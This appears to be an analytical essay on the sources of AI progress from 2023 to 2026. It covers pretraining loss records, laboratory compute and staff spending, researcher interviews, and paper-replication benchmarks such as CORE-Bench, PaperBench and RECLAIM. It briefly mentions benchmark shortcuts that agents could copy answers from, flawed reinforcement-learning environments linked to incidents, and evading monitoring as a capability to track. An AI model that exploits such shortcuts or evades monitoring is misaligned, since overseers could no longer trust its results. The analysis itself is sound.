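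In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

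Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of setting. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Progress did accelerate on the other three measures, which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easy to write. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should help most in these areas, so the pattern supports a post-training explanation. It also means that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

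The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people credit that later change to AI coding agents. nostalgebraist questions whether it was a new phenomenon, since each laboratory sped up only once, and suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse, but the suggestion is a good reason not to assume that an industry-wide trend describes every laboratory.

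### An estimate for open-weight models

A few pairs of models can't give a general rate. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates one from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can measure the base models' loss directly.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a simple formula:

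ECI = constant + b × base model's loss + c × release date

With loss held fixed, capability rose by c = 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). So if two of these models had equally good bases and came out a year apart, the newer one would typically score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so c equals 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

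The measurement seems careful. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers and used text newer than every model's training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised it. The result was similar on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. Using models from only one laboratory changed the estimate more, but it stayed within the error bars.

The full 52% of progress can't be attributed to post-training, because the yearly gain of 6.9 points includes anything that improved with time and did not lower the loss, such as longer answers. The remaining 48% is not a direct measurement of pretraining either, because Ivanov divided a trend fitted to all 19 models by the trend of only the best ones. The result also depends on which frontier is used. Epoch AI's trend for all models, open and closed, is 16.6 points a year, and dividing 6.9 by that gives 42% instead of 52%.

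The sample contained only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. Including it would probably show a larger gain at fixed loss. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for the available machine, and is unsure whether the result applies to closed laboratories. Subject to these limits, the estimate suggests that both pretraining and post-training mattered in 2025 and 2026.

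### OpenAI's thirteen base models

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the values. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

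Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the loss record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other reasonable fits put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one.

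Up to the end of 2025, this record fits well with the common account that progress moved to post-training. thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, even though capability gains had sped up in the meantime. In 2026, OpenAI's base models began improving faster than at any other time in the record, which does not fit an account in which progress stayed in post-training.

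Capability did not speed up when improvements in loss did. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026. Techkoll summarises a possible explanation proposed by METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason or check their work. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between the two skills may have varied among OpenAI's models. On this hypothesis, earlier gains came more from better use of tokens and later ones more from better prediction, so capability kept rising at a similar pace.

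Noise could also hide a break in the trend. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7. At 16.6 points a year, that interval covers more than four months of progress, so a change that began in February would be hard to see at first.

The flat part of the loss record may be partly an artifact. As thezvi notes, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a model's total error on a passage is 900, its loss is 0.90 per token when the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, but about 0.95 when a new tokenizer cuts it into 950. A switch to longer tokens could have hidden real improvement around 2024, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed something else. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole graph is an artifact, though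 thezvi doubts it. OpenAI does acknowledge that its held-out dataset is small.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Better methods are one possible cause. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used roughly half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger then clearly beat every public open base model on perplexity tests. If a company without a giant cluster can find such savings, OpenAI may have done the same, but Magic's result is not evidence of what OpenAI did.

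OpenAI may also have trained with much more compute. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, reached a loss that OpenAI's later models did not clearly beat until after GPT-5.5. Raschka would like the chart redrawn with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would help separate the two explanations. Larger runs are enough to explain the new models' loss if they fall on the old curve of loss against compute, but if they fall below it, OpenAI improved its methods or its data.

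Without compute figures, it is hard to say how large the improvement was. The compute needed for a given drop in loss depends on the floor below which loss cannot fall. Suppose the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is training compute. If the floor is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 95 times as much. Under such a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, loss should fall more and more slowly, so the record suggests that something else did change.

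AI could have sped up the work. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. On that forecast, the largest effect is still to come, though smaller effects could have come sooner. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. If so, AI help that lowered loss from February 2026 would have had to come from the much weaker models of 2025.

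gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation and argues that METR should have included it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The date is close to METR's breakpoint. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then made use of chips that had been piling up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for a very large run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the null hypothesis that more exciting explanations have to beat.

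If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's two slopes. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. That is twice the early rate and just over a quarter of the later one. The backlog explanation also implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements. There was no sign that these had run out by November, since OpenAI's unreleased internal model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2.

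gw's account already combines new methods with larger runs, and AI could have helped with both. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. But a backlog needs no sudden change in the pace of research, and it accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall, so it seems the best starting point for OpenAI's record.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

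Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes can be compared, not the values. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll relays that the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This roughly fits the backlog explanation, since OpenAI was the company with the two-year delay, but the backlog does not explain the sharp drop in Anthropic's November model.

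Larger runs seem to be a weaker explanation for Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. That limit is only about 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. In an assessment of Anthropic quoted by dprkay, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. McCandlish's remark does not cover the unreleased models, so the November drop could still have come from a larger run.

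Kaplan published the curve while arguing against relying on it too much. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

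Pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A laboratory could also easily manipulate the measure by changing its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

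The first objection matters most for a history of where progress came from, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 illustrates it best. The second is less serious because laboratories had no obvious reason to inflate their past losses, though they could have changed the numbers by accident, for example by switching tokenizers or adding more code to the training data. The third is about how companies would respond to a rule that did not exist during the period.

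Kaplan would track loss along with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Historians also need more than one measure, because OpenAI's loss record alone makes 2023 to 2025 look nearly stagnant, and capability scores alone don't show that pretraining changed in 2026.

### Whose work lowered the loss

Loss records do not show whether a base model improved because of work on data, architecture or infrastructure, or because the company bought more chips. Any of these could have produced the same line on OpenAI's chart.

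Data work is especially hard to judge because the results can depend on the choice of test data. OpenAI tests its models on code, and Ord objects that recent models are trained with more focus on code. If so, part of the fall in loss may reflect a closer match between training and test data, with little improvement elsewhere. Ivanov found similar results on code and web text for open-weight models, which eases that worry for them, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on its base models.

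The chart also dates each model by its release or evaluation, which may come long after the research behind it. According to gw, some improvements that appeared in spring 2026 came from research done in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving and most attention was on reasoning models. A flat line can therefore mean that few people were working on pretraining, or that many were but their work had not yet reached a finished model.

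Capability gains after pretraining are just as hard to attribute to a particular cause. The roughly 21 points between GPT-4o and o3 may come mostly from new algorithms, from staff who wrote tasks and checkers, or from more compute spent on reinforcement learning. Staff numbers can also grow without the kind of work changing. dprkay notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a cause of the company's acceleration, and one considered it the biggest cause.

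## Where laboratories' computing, money and working hours go

Company accounts and interviews are more direct evidence of effort than loss records, but the figures below start in 2024, so they cover the end of the period much better than the beginning.

### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover almost all the computing it used. Epoch AI estimated a breakdown of those bills from press reports based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors. The reported costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research.

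OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so it probably paid more than $1 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the $1 billion figure. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two as $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

| Use | Cost | Share of computing | Basis |
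|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% | Estimate |
| All other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% | Remainder |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% | Press reports |

A final training run produces the released model, after earlier trial runs. GPT-4.5's was by far the largest. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the half-billion dollars. For GPT-4o, the o-series and the Sora video model, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP used and converted it to dollars.

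The finding that final runs were a small part of R&D doesn't depend much on the two-year guess. Final runs would be about 12% of R&D instead of 10% with no adjustment to the research cost, and about 8% with a three-year spread. The investor documents are a bigger weakness, because they date from September 2024 and so had to project the last quarter. The inference figure also leaves out what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

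The breakdown is good evidence that OpenAI spent far more on preparation and exploration than on final training runs. Not all of the $4.5 billion was money for new ideas, however. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists synthetic data and models that a company never releases alongside experiments. The breakdown also doesn't show whether the exploration was about architecture, data or post-training, because a trial of a new attention mechanism and a trial of a new data filter look identical on a cloud bill.

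A model can take more compute to develop than its predecessor even if its final training run is smaller. Epoch AI believes GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly triple its total computing budget for 2025.

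### MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

One company in one year might be unusual. Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D computing costs. Denain and Wu compared those costs with the final runs of models released about a quarter later. They estimated the cost of each run as:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

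Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.4 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $6.7 million.

Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The R&D totals come from filings, but the run costs are estimates with wide error bars. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes work on those models.

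Denain and Wu expected laboratories behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. A comparison of three companies can't confirm the idea, but it suggests that heavy spending on exploration is normal well beyond OpenAI.

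These comparisons also measure dollars spent, not computation performed. A dollar spent on experiments buys less useful computation than a dollar spent on final runs, because experiments involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, a split of 60 to 40. It inferred the second figure from a reported profit margin. Anthropic then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before selling shares in the United States. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most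 of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that money went to R&D and that less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

Even a company with $16.3 billion of revenue in six months used most of its computing for R&D. The two figures for the share used to serve customers are based on different accounting, so the apparent fall since 2025 is not reliable evidence of a trend.

Suppliers' filings help less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. This is a good measure of how much computing Anthropic has agreed to rent, but it doesn't show how the company divides that computing among its uses.

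### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

Reinforcement learning appears to have taken up more computing relative to pretraining from 2022 to 2026, as would be expected if work moved to post-training. The evidence is a set of figures for four models or model families, each of which measures something different.

| Model | Later training as a share of pretraining | What the figure counts |
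|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 0.3% | Compute for all the extra training, as estimated by Davidson and colleagues |
| OpenAI's o-series, 2024 | 1 to 30% | FLOP relative to the base model, a range assumed by Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | about 19% | Calendar days for all post-training, against days of base training |
| Beam, 2026 | at least 170% | Chip time for reinforcement learning alone, against pretraining alone |

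The o-series range is weak evidence because OpenAI did not disclose the figure and Epoch AI chose a range wide enough to cover its uncertainty. The Olmo figure counts days, so it doesn't account for any difference in the number of chips. Only the Beam figure compares the two stages in chip time, calculated from Reflection's GPU counts and the length of each run.

Beam's reinforcement learning took 1.7 times as much chip time as its pretraining, but the ratio would be different in FLOP. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Beam's pretraining ran at 21%. If its reinforcement learning ran at 10% on the same type of chip,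 it would have used about 0.8 times as many FLOP as pretraining, despite costing more.

Chip time is the better measure of effort, because a laboratory pays for the hours whether or not the chips are busy. By that measure, reinforcement learning grew from a minor addition to using more chip time than pretraining in at least one recent model. The four data points come from three organisations and each measures something different, so they can't show how fast this happened at any one laboratory.

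Epoch AI argues that OpenAI kept GPT-5's training relatively small because scaling it up further would have taken time, and the company was under strong market pressure. Epoch expected larger runs to return once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. On this view, OpenAI could not expand post-training simply by buying chips, because it also lacked some of the know-how, which takes staff time to acquire.

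### Data and staff in the accounts

Spending on data is harder to find than spending on chips because it falls under several headings. The cost of generating synthetic data counts as computing, and the salaries of people who filter data or write reinforcement learning environments count as staff costs. Payments to outside experts and data suppliers should normally fall under other expenses. Epoch AI's breakdowns of spending at three companies list none of these separately.

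| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other expenses | 15% | 23% |
| Other expenses | | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Basis | Press reports and estimates | Filing | Filing |

(The MiniMax figures need some care. Epoch AI gives its R&D computing as $142 million for these three quarters, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters ending at the same time.)

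The table gives a rough upper limit on what the companies paid outsiders for data, human experts and environments. Other expenses, which also include unrelated purchases, were $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai. Anthropic's staff and other expenses together were $2.9 billion. Each figure is well below what the same company spent on R&D computing, so unless the companies booked purchased data as computing, they spent less on data than on R&D computing.

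Spending is a poor measure of how much work went into data. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D computing as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much, so a large team of data engineers can cost less than a few big experiments. K2-Horizon's contributor list, which shows that 45% of core contributors worked on data, is therefore consistent with financial accounts in which data hardly appears.

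### How researchers describe their time

Two small interview studies from 2024 give some indication of how researchers divide their time between tasks such as thinking about new methods and looking for bugs, which budgets don't record.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, asking them to describe a typical day's work, say which tasks AI might take over within five years, and comment on two proposed tests for AI agents. Three participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial laboratories, two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one worked at a start-up. Four of the eight had helped develop leading language models.

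Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of choosing the right idea, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took much longer, and all eight said they can be time-consuming. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. Another had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention. More senior participants did less of this work themselves as they moved into managing others.

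Only two participants, both working at large scale, described running experiments as a substantial task of its own. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and their scheduled times. The other prepared and launched batches of experiments, and tried to make sure that cluster faults stopped none of them. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned such work. The second participant also thought that building and curating datasets took significant research effort.

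Owen did not measure hours, so these answers don't reliably show how participants divide their working week. Participants disagreed even more about how much time they would save if an AI could carry out well-defined experiments. One estimated 60% of their time, and another estimated "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is mainly about waiting for computing. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, found through the interviewers' professional networks. Participants imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then estimated how long a real project that had lasted at least a month would take in this scenario.

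Most of them said the running time of experiments was the main obstacle to going faster. One said this was already the case, because a backlog of jobs was waiting for chips. For small experiments, the main limit was usually the time needed to write the code.

The interviewers did not ask how people divided their time, but the answers allow a rough calculation. Suppose a fraction w of a project is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, and everything else goes 30 times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by:

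1 / (w + (1 − w)/30)

One researcher expected the project to go 50% faster. If that means 1.5 times the original speed, w, the share of the project's duration spent waiting, is about 66%. Another expected a tenfold speed-up, which makes w about 7%. Two more gave ranges between 2-fold and 11-fold, and the fifth gave no figure. The real share would be higher if the copies also found ways to shorten the experiments. People can do other things while a job runs, so w is not a share of anyone's working hours.

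Their estimates for bugs vary just as much. The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment ever had a bug. The answers were 5%, 30%, 1.5 to 2 times, and 2 to 5 times, the last from two people. These answers imply that bugs take up from 5% to 80% of the time spent on that part. The estimates may differ partly because some participants counted only coding errors, while a broader definition would include running an experiment to answer a misguided question.

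Together, the studies make it plausible that choosing ideas takes a small part of working time, and that coding, debugging and waiting take most of it. The split among those three probably depends on the size of the experiments. Thirteen people recruited largely through personal contacts and publications can't give an average for the field. Both sets of interviews predate o1, so they don't cover the growth of reinforcement learning that followed.

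A participant in the Forethought interviews said that fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of compute and that talent limits it more than chips do. If that was generally true in 2024, a laboratory could have moved many people into post-training before the change was visible in its computing bill.

### Whether research was always mostly engineering

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that little has changed, because researchers in 2017 also spent most of their days writing and fixing code. On this view, the difference is that the jobs are now bigger and outsiders hear more about them.

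The interviews support part of this objection. Owen's participant spent a month on sparse attention, which is architecture research, and that month consisted largely of implementation and testing. Owen also finds that researchers follow the same cycle of planning, building, running experiments and studying the results whether they are working on a new layer or a new dataset. A laboratory could therefore move everyone from architecture to data without changing how much of the day they spend on engineering.

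Another participant told Owen that "most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering", and that nearly everyone else manages the people doing the engineering. "Nowadays" suggests a change, but the participant gave no earlier figure.

Scale, however, can create work that hardly existed before. Sutskever says the Transformer's inventors used at most 64 GPUs for any one experiment. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used roughly 600 to 1,600 times as many chips, each much faster. Hardware faults are an occasional nuisance with 64 chips, but the Llama 3 run stopped so often that Meta's engineers had to build software to cope. This explanation fits the contrast in Owen's study between people who ran large experiments and those who ran small ones.

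Some of the apparent shift may reflect changes in what gets reported. One of Owen's participants said that a typical research paper would leave out much of their work because it involved dealing with problems in large computing clusters. If papers from 2017 left out such work too, comparing them with the detailed model reports of 2026 would exaggerate the change. Training logs and contributor lists have made some of this work easier to see, but they don't show how much of it went unrecorded earlier.

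The objection also leaves open what the engineers were working on. Owen recruited people who had worked on architecture and algorithms, on post-training or on large models, so the mix of topics in the interviews reflects the recruitment rather than the field. Neither study follows a laboratory over time or provides figures for 2017. Owen suggests using screen recordings or something similar to measure how researchers spend their time. To test whether work has shifted away from architecture, a laboratory would have to repeat those measurements over several years and record the subject of the work as well as the activity, since an hour of debugging could be spent on a new attention layer or a data filter.

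## What benchmarks based on research papers ask an AI to do

Working hours are hard to measure, so people usually use benchmarks to estimate how much AI research an AI could do. Many of these benchmarks take their tasks from published papers. *NatureBench* (2026) sorts the paper-based ones by whether an AI has to read, reproduce, check or rediscover an already published finding.

Benchmarks based on research papers have a bounded question, fixed data, a clear metric and modest compute. The ones below test agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and react to the results. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the work the agent has to do.

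### Four benchmarks

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, gives the agent the most material. Each task provides the code and data from one paper in computer science, medicine or social science, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about its output. There are 45 test tasks at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the code, the data and a README file, so it has to work out what to install and which script to run. The tasks need little computing power because the builders chose only code they knew would run on a local machine. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

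By 2026 the best agents were close to a perfect score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* and found 15 errors in the hard tasks, including wrong reference answers. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as a results file in the repository that an agent could copy the answer from. After they corrected the benchmark, the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 51% with one scaffold and 95% with another.

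Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues built *MLE-bench* (2024) from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The competitions are bounded tasks, like those based on papers. Engineers picked them from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). Each task includes the original description, a dataset newly split into training and test data, grading code and the human leaderboard. The agent has 24 hours to train a model and submit a file of predictions. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports difficulty levels ranging from under two hours of human work to more than ten. Only 15 of the 75 tasks are in the hardest group, according to *The FM Agent* (2025).

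When MLE-bench was released, OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. A year later, the system in *The FM Agent* beat every rival in its comparison on all of the benchmark's measures. *FML-bench* (2025) criticises MLE-bench for emphasising data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions, perhaps at the expense of core machine learning. But data pipelines are a large part of frontier laboratories' work. A bigger difference from that work is that Kaggle competitors start with a dataset someone else has already collected.

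*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI agent one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference, with some clarifications from the paper's authors. The agent has to write all the code needed to repeat the experiments, without looking at the authors' code or the marking scheme. In the first tests, each agent had one A10, a modest data-centre GPU, for up to 12 hours. The testers then ran the code on a fresh machine, so that the agent couldn't simply type in the right numbers.

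Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0%. o1 reached 24.4% with a different scaffold that kept it from quitting early. The researchers also recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and kept the best of three attempts at each paper. On three papers, these people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

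Recent PaperBench scores are far higher because they come from an easier test, PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported Code-Dev scores of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4% on that version in 2025, although the judge and the scaffold have since changed. Starace and colleagues fitted a line relating o1's scores on the two versions, and on that line 93% would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark. But the correlation was only 0.48, and 93% is far above o1's average, so this is little more than a guess. Starace and colleagues also warned that future models might have trained on the original code, which is online for nearly all the papers.

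*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger and newer set of tasks, built from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, another major conference. Each task has a single target number. For a paper on a method called SharpZO, the agent has to run its own experiment and reach 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance, on a set of satellite images. It can use anything the original researchers released. Each paper has its own compute budget, up to 96 hours on one H100 chip. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 together used 96 hours of chip time every 21 seconds.

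In RECLAIM, a language model grades each attempt by reading the logs and outputs, and treats the agent's own report as unverified. It gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers when their code, data and trained model were all public. The best result was 27% when the agent had to train the model, and 15% when it also had to write the code. None of the four agents tested used the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents might do better.

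Full reproduction is still hard for a leading model, at least in other sciences. 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) reports on PaperBenchX, a set of 93 replication tasks from the company UniPat AI. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, fully reproduced 13 papers (13.98%).

### One paper and its 437 graded items

One of PaperBench's tasks uses *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, or FRE, by Frans and colleagues. FRE trains an agent before anyone has chosen its goal. One network learns to compress a reward function, the rule that scores the agent's behaviour, into a short code. A second network learns to act well given any of these codes. Given a few examples of a new reward, the system can pursue it without more training.

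To grade an attempt, the benchmark's builders and one of the paper's authors broke the replication down into a tree of requirements. One path narrows from reproducing the paper to implementing its methods, then the model architecture, then the encoder-decoder network, then the encoder. It ends with a requirement that the encoder sort rewards into 32 bins by scaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A scaled reward of 0.4 becomes 12.8 and goes into bin 12.

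The judge, a language model, reads the relevant files and gives that last item a 1 or a 0. The score of each requirement higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If two requirements have weights of 3 and 1 and score 0.5 and 1, the one above them scores 0.625. The score at the top of the tree is the final score.

There are three types of graded item. The scores below cover more than the FRE task. The o1 scores are averages over all 20 papers, while the human scores are for the best attempts at three papers.

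| Type of item | What the judge checks | Items for FRE | Items for all papers | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement the step correctly | 306 | 3,674 | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | The step ran | 124 | 4,076 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | The output agrees with the paper | 7 | 566 | 0.0% | 8.9% |

Only 7% of the items concern results, although the score depends on how the items are weighted, not how many there are. A result item can test for a pattern instead of an exact number. For example, an item for another paper, *What Will My Model Forget?*, tests whether removing part of a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup.

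On the FRE task, o1 scored between 28% and 37% in three runs. An agent could get a score like that from plausible code without reproducing any of the findings. Across the whole benchmark, the agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which suggests most never attempted the full experiments.

### The same task on Epoch AI's list

A description of a researcher's job helps in judging how much of it such a task covers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on a United States database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. The database itself is far too general for this purpose. The first task listed under its closest match to a frontier AI researcher is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

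Epoch AI's list from June 2026 has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. In the fourth category, "Run", staff monitor training and evaluation runs, operate large clusters, and keep the service that customers use working.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task:

- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
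- **2:** AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI does large pieces under close direction.
- **4:** AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the output.
- **5:** AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

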